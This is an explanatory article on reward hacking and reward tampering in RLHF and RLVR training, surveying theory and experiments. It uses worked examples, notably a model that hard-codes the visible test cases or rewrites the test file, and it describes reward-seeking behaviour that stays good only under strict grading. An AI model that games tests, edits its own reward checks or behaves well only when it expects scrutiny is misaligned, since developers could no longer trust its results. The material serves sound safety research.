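# Specification gaming and reward tampering in RLHF and RLVR, and how to evaluate a model after training

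## What RLHF and RLVR reward, and what can go wrong

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a measure as written but misses its purpose. Most authors who write about language models call it reward hacking. It arises in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system makes attempts, receives a number (the reward) for each one, and shifts towards whatever earned higher numbers. Reward tampering is the narrower problem of a system altering the process that computes its reward.

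Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning late in training, with rewards from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network trained on human judgements predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, such as an answer key or a suite of tests, determines whether an answer passes. Both are proxy rewards because they stand in for the intended goal, which is whatever the developer wants from the model, whether or not anyone can measure it. A rising reward can therefore mean that the model is doing better work, that it has picked up a harmless habit that happens to score well, or that it is exploiting the score.

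Much of the modern discussion goes back to a boat-racing game in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle in a lagoon and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

### From text predictor to policy

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any text but doesn't necessarily do what a user asks. Post-training teaches it to do that. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides post-training into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers and learns their form. In preference tuning,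 it learns taste from a learned model that scores its answers. In RLVR, it learns from a program that checks its answers.

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training makes answers with high rewards more likely and answers with low rewards less likely. Anything the reward leaves out has no direct influence on the result.

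### RLHF: a score learned from comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers, who first wrote example answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

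The next step turns comparisons into a number. Researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden quality $r$ and the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference in quality:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Two answers of equal quality split the votes evenly. A lead of 1 wins 73 percent of them and a lead of 2 wins 88 percent. The reward model is a network $r_\phi$ that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. To fit it, researchers adjust its parameters $\phi$ until the labellers' recorded choices are as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

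$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The loss is close to zero for a pair when the reward model puts the preferred answer well ahead, and it grows when the reward model has the order wrong. Only differences enter the formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that one can add any amount that depends on the prompt alone without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy. A reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore carries no information about which prompt got the better answer.

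A reward model's score loses much of the human judgement it is meant to represent. Labellers in the InstructGPT project agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and the choices of a held-out group with 69.6 percent accuracy. The labellers also had to guess what users meant, because they hadn't written the prompts themselves. During training, the researchers asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user, but in the final evaluation they asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". So even a reward model that predicted every training label correctly would have measured something other than what its developers wanted.

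The last step trains the policy against the reward model. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Training maximises the average reward of the policy's answers minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues added it to reduce overoptimisation,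 which is training after a higher proxy reward has stopped bringing better results.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives it in one line. Apart from a factor of $\beta$, the objective equals $\log Z(x)$ minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are the same.

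The ideal outcome of RLHF is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher. The higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, 7.4 times as likely with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$.

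The formula's only measure of quality is the reward model's score, so an error in that score enters the exponent just as a real difference in quality does. With $\beta = 0.05$, a typical small value, an answer that the starting model gives a thousand times less often than another becomes equally likely under the optimal policy if the reward model scores it about 0.35 points higher. If those 0.35 points come from a bias toward confident tone or bulleted lists, the optimal policy will have that bias too. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, whether the higher scores reflect better answers or errors in the reward model.

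Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula in direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The objective is unchanged, so training still depends on what the labellers happened to reward.

### RLVR: a score from an automatic check

Some tasks can be scored without asking people which answer they prefer. An arithmetic problem has a right answer, and code can be run against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. Its training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems, for which the verifier extracted the final answer and compared it with the key. The other half stated constraints that the answer had to meet, and each of these prompts had its own checking program.

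The method became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the company DeepSeek reports training a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it to imitate examples. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could check it. For competition programming, the system ran the model's code against predefined test cases. The model also earned a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had observed that the model being trained tends to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

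*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the key advantage of RLVR is the absence of reward-model error. It names only one failure mode, an answer that passes verification without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. This failure can take many forms. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that a check on the final answer ignores how the model got there, so a correct guess with an invented justification earns the same reward as a proof. According to *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating tasks for RLVR, training moves the model towards solutions that pass the verifiers.

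Pass or fail is very little information per answer, and the usual way to get more out of it is to compare several answers to the same question. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works as follows. The current policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one question; R1-Zero used 16 and DeepSeekMath 64. The grader (whatever does the scoring, here the verifier) gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then converts the rewards into advantages:

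$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage means that the answer beat the average of its group, and the update raises its probability. A negative advantage lowers it. When the reward covers the whole answer, every token in the answer receives the same advantage, so a brilliant step and a pointless one in the same passing answer get equal credit. The full objective is

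$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio much beyond a narrow band in a single update.

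The KL penalty often constrains the policy less in RLVR than in RLHF. *DeepSeek-R1* set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty discouraged the policy from moving far between replacements but did not limit its total movement. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, drops the penalty. The reason is presumably that a verifier, unlike a reward model, does not become inaccurate on unfamiliar answers. That is true of an answer key, but it is a less safe assumption for a test suite, which covers only the cases its author thought of.

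### Eight answers to one coding task

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the number of days between two dates. It works in a folder with a test file that it can read, which contains four pairs of dates and the correct result for each. The model writes eight answers. Six fail the tests, mostly because they mishandle leap years. The remaining two pass. One computes the number of days correctly for any pair of dates. The other contains a list of the four pairs from the test file with their expected results, and returns zero for everything else.

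The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each passing answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. (These figures use the population standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention, and the sample version gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The update strengthens the list of four results as much as the real solution. It also weakens an honest attempt with one leap-year mistake as much as it weakens nonsense.

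Cheating can earn a larger advantage on harder tasks. If the model cannot yet handle leap years, the list may be the only one of the eight answers to pass. Its advantage is then +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a lone success stand out more against its group. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers get the same result. Some researchers propose leaving it out, but that reduces the weight of rare successes on hard questions, which may be the most useful signal the model gets. The algorithm cannot tell from the rewards alone whether a rare success is real or a cheat.

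We can calculate the effect from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which RLVR shares when it keeps the KL penalty. Suppose the starting policy gives the honest solution one time in eight, the list one time in eight, and failures the rest of the time. Both passing answers have reward 1, so their probabilities rise relative to failures by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that factor is about 22,000, so failures almost disappear and the two passing answers each have a probability of about one half. The pass rate rises from 25 percent to nearly 100, and the share of honest solutions from 12.5 percent to about 50. The model has improved at the task, but half of its passing answers are cheating.

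A real run never reaches this optimum, and the split may not be even during training. Looking up expected results works on any task with a readable test file, whereas knowledge of leap years helps only with dates, so training on varied tasks would probably reinforce the cheat more. Wang and colleagues make this argument more generally, suggesting that optimisation drifts towards the evaluator's blind spots because high reward takes less effort there.

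*DeepSeekMath* acknowledged this problem early, noting that existing algorithms "fully TRUST" the reward signal although nobody can guarantee that it is reliable. It points out that even a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning steps had errors in about 20 percent of its labels. It also found that reinforcement learning made the majority answer among many samples more accurate but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. This fits the reweighting picture, in which training raises the frequency of outputs the model could already produce. If those outputs include a lookup list, training could make that more frequent too.

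### Four ways to raise the score, and a fifth case

Over a longer run on tasks like this one, the pass rate could rise for quite different reasons.

The model may learn how leap years work. Its functions then return correct results for dates outside the test file too, which benefits anyone who uses them.

The model may learn where to put its code instead of how to write better code. Suppose the instructions ask for a function inside a marked block, and the test program reads only that block. Early in training, the model sometimes writes a correct function in the middle of an explanation and fails the test. Later it uses the block every time, so its score rises even though its functions are no better.

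The third possibility is the list of four results, which is fitted to the visible tests. The fourth is that the model changes the test file, which requires permission to write to the folder. For example, it could replace the expected results with whatever its faulty function returns, or delete the tests that fail.

A benign shift is a change from training that raises the proxy reward without harming the intended goal, such as the improvement with leap years or the change of format. An exploitative shift is a change whose gain in proxy reward vanishes or reverses under a better measure of the intended goal. The list is exploitative because it fails on a fifth pair of dates, and the edited test file is exploitative because the code still fails the original tests. The better measure has to cover everything the developer asked for, including format. If it accepted code anywhere in the answer,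 it would show no gain from the marked block, and the requested change of format would be misclassified as exploitative.

An exploitative shift makes specification gaming more common. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare this behaviour to a student copying another's homework to get the marks without learning the material. One of their examples is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the red block upside down instead. They say gaming is hard to separate from good solutions because a surprising solution may be exactly what the designer hoped for, like AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol. On their account, such solutions lie on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, with no objective way to tell them apart. Where a solution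 falls depends on what the designer wanted, and the specification is by assumption an imperfect record of that.

Editing the test file is both specification gaming and reward tampering, because the tests compute the reward. The list of four results exploits the narrowness of the grading process but leaves the process intact. Krakovna and colleagues trace tampering to an assumption that designers rarely state, that the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. Every specification exists physically, as a file on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and an agent that acts in the world may be able to affect it. Their example of an agent influencing preferences is a navigation system that nudges people towards destinations that are easier to get to. Usage varies between authors. Wang and colleagues list reward tampering among the terms that are synonymous with reward hacking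 or close to it, and put the rewriting of tests in a separate class, exploitation at the level of the environment. Programmers often change outdated tests, and a model that does so on request is not tampering unless those tests also determine its reward.

In the fifth case, the model gives a good answer. It may write the correct function because it expects a grader to try other dates, but it would have written the list if it had expected nobody to look. Behaviour that depends in this way on beliefs about what the grader rewards is called reward-seeking. Wang and colleagues describe how it could develop as a model, over many small exploits, learns to represent its evaluator separately from the task. While the grading is strict, a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as one that just solves the problem, so researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader to tell them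 apart.

### Why the training score cannot tell them apart

All five cases earn a reward of 1 on the date task because the training score depends only on the grader's output, which is the same for all of them. Wang and colleagues describe this as compression: a reward maps many behaviours to one number, and the policy can exchange behaviours that share a number without changing its reward. Longer training and more samples do not distinguish these behaviours, because each still receives the same reward. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, gives a general reason for suspicion but no way to tell which runs to suspect.

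Developers notice the difference when they measure something besides the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in the model's later training, which also used a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, declined. The developers then restricted preference-based rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 training steps. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

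A second measure, such as a benchmark score, also needs interpretation, because it can fall when developers accept a trade-off. The DeepSeek developers found that their models mixed languages within a single line of reasoning, so they added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered the score on a coding benchmark. The developers kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read. A chart of that run would also show the reward rising while a benchmark score fell.

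## Theory: when optimising a proxy harms the goal

A reward that rises while the result gets worse is an instance of Goodhart's law, which comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular, but attempts to formalise it mathematically are only a few years old.

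Taken literally, Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is false of some training runs. R1-Zero, for example, became much better at competition mathematics during training. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Theorists try to establish when each form holds and when neither does.

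### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, began with the strictest possible standard. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward and the average true reward of a policy $\pi$. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

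and unhackable if no such pair exists. A proxy that gives every policy the same reward passes this test, but it is useless for training. A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does also passes, but it is as hard to write down as the true reward itself. The interesting proxies would lie somewhere in between.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Roughly, leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe here if together they are worth no more than any single room it includes.

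This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Tossing a coin and cleaning the attic only on heads averages 0.5 on both measures. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy reward and halves the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all random policies are allowed, a proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and not constant. Then some policy is best on both rewards and some policy is worst on both. Consider a mixture that follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both average rewards rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy ties with the mixture on true reward at some $\lambda = \alpha$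 and on proxy reward at some $\lambda = \beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them beats that policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the proxy hackable. So $\alpha$ must equal $\beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards therefore rank all policies identically.

This short argument assumes that the policy can toss its coin once and stick with the outcome. Skalse and colleagues use a longer argument for policies that must randomise again at every step. It relies on average reward being linear in how often a policy visits each situation. The short argument is enough for a language model that answers a single prompt, because a mixture of two distributions over answers is also a distribution over answers.

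The result can change when only finitely many policies are available, as with the robot's all-or-nothing cleaning plans. If at least two of the policies behave differently, an unhackable proxy between the extremes always exists. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help. Both sets still leave room for small continuous changes in every direction, which is enough for the proof to hold.

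The theorem describes what could happen, because the definition counts a bad pair of policies even if training would never reach either of them. Some of the cases it counts are harmless. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would do badly on its proxy and very well on the true reward, but no one expects training to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues admit that the standard may be too strict and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a trained policy before deploying it.

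### Rare errors and the KL penalty

RLHF limits optimisation with a KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine whether this penalty can protect the true quality of the answers. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error, and find that much depends on how often $X$ is extreme for answers sampled from the starting model. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

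If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. One such policy raises the total probability of answers that score above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of how many times more probable those answers have become. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as $t$ increases.

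The table shows this calculation for $c = 5$ and two invented error distributions. In one, the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, a power law with a heavy tail. In the other, it is $e^{-t}$, which counts as a light tail.

| Error distribution | Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding $t$ | Rise in average reward | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,000 | 0.005 | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| Power law | 1,000,000 | 0.000005 | 7.5 | 0.00014 |
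| Exponential | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Exponential | 1,000,000 | 0.000005 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Under the power law, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in average reward shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. The resulting policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model, except that very rarely it gives an answer with an extremely high score. Its average reward is high, but its true quality is no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

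Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality give the opposite result. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, which equals $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the error factor doesn't change the distribution of quality, so true quality rises as much as it would without error. Kwa and colleagues prove that it rises without limit as $\beta$ shrinks, if quality has no upper limit.

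To find out which case applies in practice, they used two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found none that would let a policy gain much reward at a small KL divergence. Using the best string in 1 percent of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 and require a KL divergence of more than 13.

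These measurements are puzzling because researchers had already observed overoptimisation in experiments with learned reward models, and it should not occur when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent. They give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error. A very high score then almost always comes from a mediocre answer with a large error, so selecting for still higher scores does not produce better answers.

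Majka and El-Mhamdi later dropped the assumption of independence. Suppose that the goal $G$ and the error follow a joint normal distribution around zero, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Among outcomes whose proxy score $M$ exceeds a high threshold $m$, the average value of the goal is then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

With $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and no covariance, outcomes that score above 10 are worth about 8. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that selecting harder on the proxy always improves the goal if the goal varies more than the error. Otherwise, selecting harder can lower the goal even when both tails are light. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, for example, the same formula gives $-0.25m$.

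They also found that the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group falls to zero even when the goal keeps rising, which they call the benign form of Goodhart's law. A weak correlation among a model's highest-scoring answers is therefore not evidence that training has gone wrong. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and the goal shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. It shrinks faster when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of what one would expect from the results for independent errors.

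Even if errors are heavy-tailed, training may not find the policies that Kwa and colleagues construct. They think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow, in which case quality may improve too. They are more worried about setups that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the reward is high, a policy trained this way can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, in exchange for worse ordinary answers. A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but the bound can distort the reward. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

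### Correlation that breaks under optimisation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that Skalse and colleagues' standard is too restrictive to describe the proxies people use. Designers pick a proxy because it tracks the goal in the situations they have in mind. The paper therefore starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model after supervised fine-tuning. A proxy is reasonable if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

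In one example, a few self-driving cars regulated traffic in a simulator. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when humans drive. Trained to maximise average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The base policy is a convenient but low threshold. In the date task, honest solutions became more common even though half of the passing answers ended up as lookup lists. The policy was better than the base policy, so by this definition no reward hacking occurred. An evaluation that only measures whether the model improved would also miss the lists.

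The definition does lead to a guarantee. Measure improvements over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true improvement} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) is another measure of how far the policy has moved. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy improvement of 0.9 at $\chi^2 = 1$ guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.375. If the policy moves further, to $\chi^2 = 4$, for a proxy improvement of 1.1, the right-hand side is negative and guarantees nothing. To use the bound, a developer has to know $r$, and that takes some measurement of the true reward.

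Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising $\chi^2$ instead of KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, while $\chi^2$ averages that factor itself, minus one. An answer that has become a thousand times more probable counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the $\chi^2$ average. For any error with finite variance, even a heavy-tailed one, the average error can rise by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a policy cannot gain much from rare extreme answers while $\chi^2$ stays small.

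They also propose comparing the situations that two policies end up in, as well as the actions the policies choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the base policy's, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for agents that use tools over many steps, because small changes in behaviour can add up.

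The new penalty did better than the usual one in the experiments, but the size of its advantage varied. In the diabetes simulation, the base policy earned a true reward of −72.6 thousand, and training without a penalty earned −599 thousand. The usual KL penalty on actions reached −73.4 thousand, no better than the base policy, while the $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions reached −47.6 thousand. In RLHF the difference was small, with 16.94 for $\chi^2$ and 16.81 for KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without a penalty. The "true" reward in RLHF came from a larger reward model rather than human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on that model for comparison because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

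Later work has used the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* to assess other methods. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it as a less strict alternative to Skalse and colleagues' definition, and proves that its own repaired proxy is not hackable in the *Correlated Proxies* sense.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

The danger in RLVR is that some wrong answers earn the same score of 1 as correct ones. Heavy tails are not the problem, because a verifier that gives only 0 or 1 cannot produce extreme scores. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) models this danger with two quantities. Acceptance, $p$, is the share of all answers that pass the verifier, and $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which the paper calls hacks. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers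 that are correct is $p(1-q)$. Training raises $p$ without measuring $q$.

In the following made-up run, the reward nearly doubles while correctness falls by a fifth.

| | Accepted, $p$ | Wrong among accepted, $q$ | Correct, $p(1-q)$ | Accepted but wrong, $pq$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Later | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

With acceptance at 0.90, correctness stays above its starting value as long as $q$ is below 0.5. More generally, correctness falls at any moment when

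$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass. A model can therefore still be improving while hacks make up a growing share of its accepted answers.

Step-by-step training can change $q$ even though hacks and correct answers earn the same reward and the exact optimum under a KL penalty leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose a model has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, with a separate adjustable parameter for each. If $p_H$ and $p_G$ are the probabilities of the hack and the correct answer, the logarithm of $p_H/p_G$ changes at the rate $(1-p)(p_H - p_G)$. The accepted answer that is already more common becomes even more common relative to the other, because its probability responds more strongly to each update.

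In a real network the answers share parameters, and the rate becomes

$$p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected answers. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so hacks tend to reinforce themselves. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. In the date task, a habit of opening the test file before writing any code might have that effect, since it helps an honest attempt a little and a lookup list a lot.

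Moya and colleagues simulated this process with eight prompts, each with 16 correct answers, 16 hacks and 16 rejected answers. The acceptance rate started at two thirds. When hacks made up 10 percent of accepted answers at the start, reward and correctness both improved. At 30 percent, correctness improved for a while and then declined. At 50 percent, it declined throughout. A small neural network gave the same three patterns. The features of the rejected answers also affected the outcome. In another set of runs that all began at 30 percent, changing only those features made correctness decline early, late or not at all.

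They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to translate six digits into twelve by a given rule, using a verifier that checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of test answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The researchers had first trained the model on examples that copied the hint, so the experiment shows how fast training can amplify an available hack, but not how often a model would discover one.

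Their most important result for evaluation is that the training record, meaning every prompt, answer, reward and parameter update of a run, can be identical whether or not the accepted answers include hacks. Two worlds can have the same verifier even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are hacks in the other. The training procedure never uses correctness, so with the same random choices it samples the same answers, assigns the same rewards and makes the same updates in both worlds. A monitor that relies on the record alone must therefore raise its alarm equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

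Even if we know that some accepted answers are hacks, we can't tell from the record which ones, because any labelling of the accepted answers as right or wrong fits the record as well as the reverse labelling. A monitor that judges a particular answer from the record will therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of the two labellings. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers.

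This result also applies to a KL penalty, since the penalty uses no information about correctness. Moya and colleagues show that the share of hacks can differ from its value in the starting model by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence, and that $K$ cannot exceed $(1-p_0)/\beta$ if training starts from the reference model with acceptance $p_0$. If $p_0$ is 0.5, these bounds guarantee a change of at most 10 percentage points only when $\beta$ is at least 25. At $\beta = 25$, the optimal policy raises the odds of a passing answer by only 4 percent, so the model would learn almost nothing.

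These are worst-case guarantees, and they apply to monitors with no outside knowledge of the task. A programmer who reads the lookup list in the date task recognises it as a cheat because they know what the function is for, and that knowledge rules out the world in which the list is correct. The theorems thus give a formal reason to evaluate a model with information from outside the reward channel, such as hidden tests, human review or another source of correct answers.

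A modest amount of such information can be enough. Moya and colleagues checked whether accepted answers were really correct and used the results to push each update away from hacks. The small language model reached 97.2 percent correctness when they checked every accepted answer, and 95.2 percent when they checked a random quarter. The labels in this experiment were perfect, and the random selection gave every accepted answer a chance of being checked. The basic formula also needs an extra term when a verifier rejects correct answers, for example when working code is outside the block that the tests read.

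### When an agent has a reason to tamper

So far the verifier has stayed fixed, but a model that edits its test file changes it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent has an incentive to do this. Reward function tampering alters the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. Rewriting the expected results in a test file is an example. Input tampering instead corrupts the information the program receives about the world. If a grader worked by reading a log, a model could do this by writing "all tests passed" into the log.

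One of their examples of reward function tampering relies on a real bug. In some versions of Super Mario, a player can run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use this to set its own score. In a purely hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, with a reward function that always gives the maximum reward.

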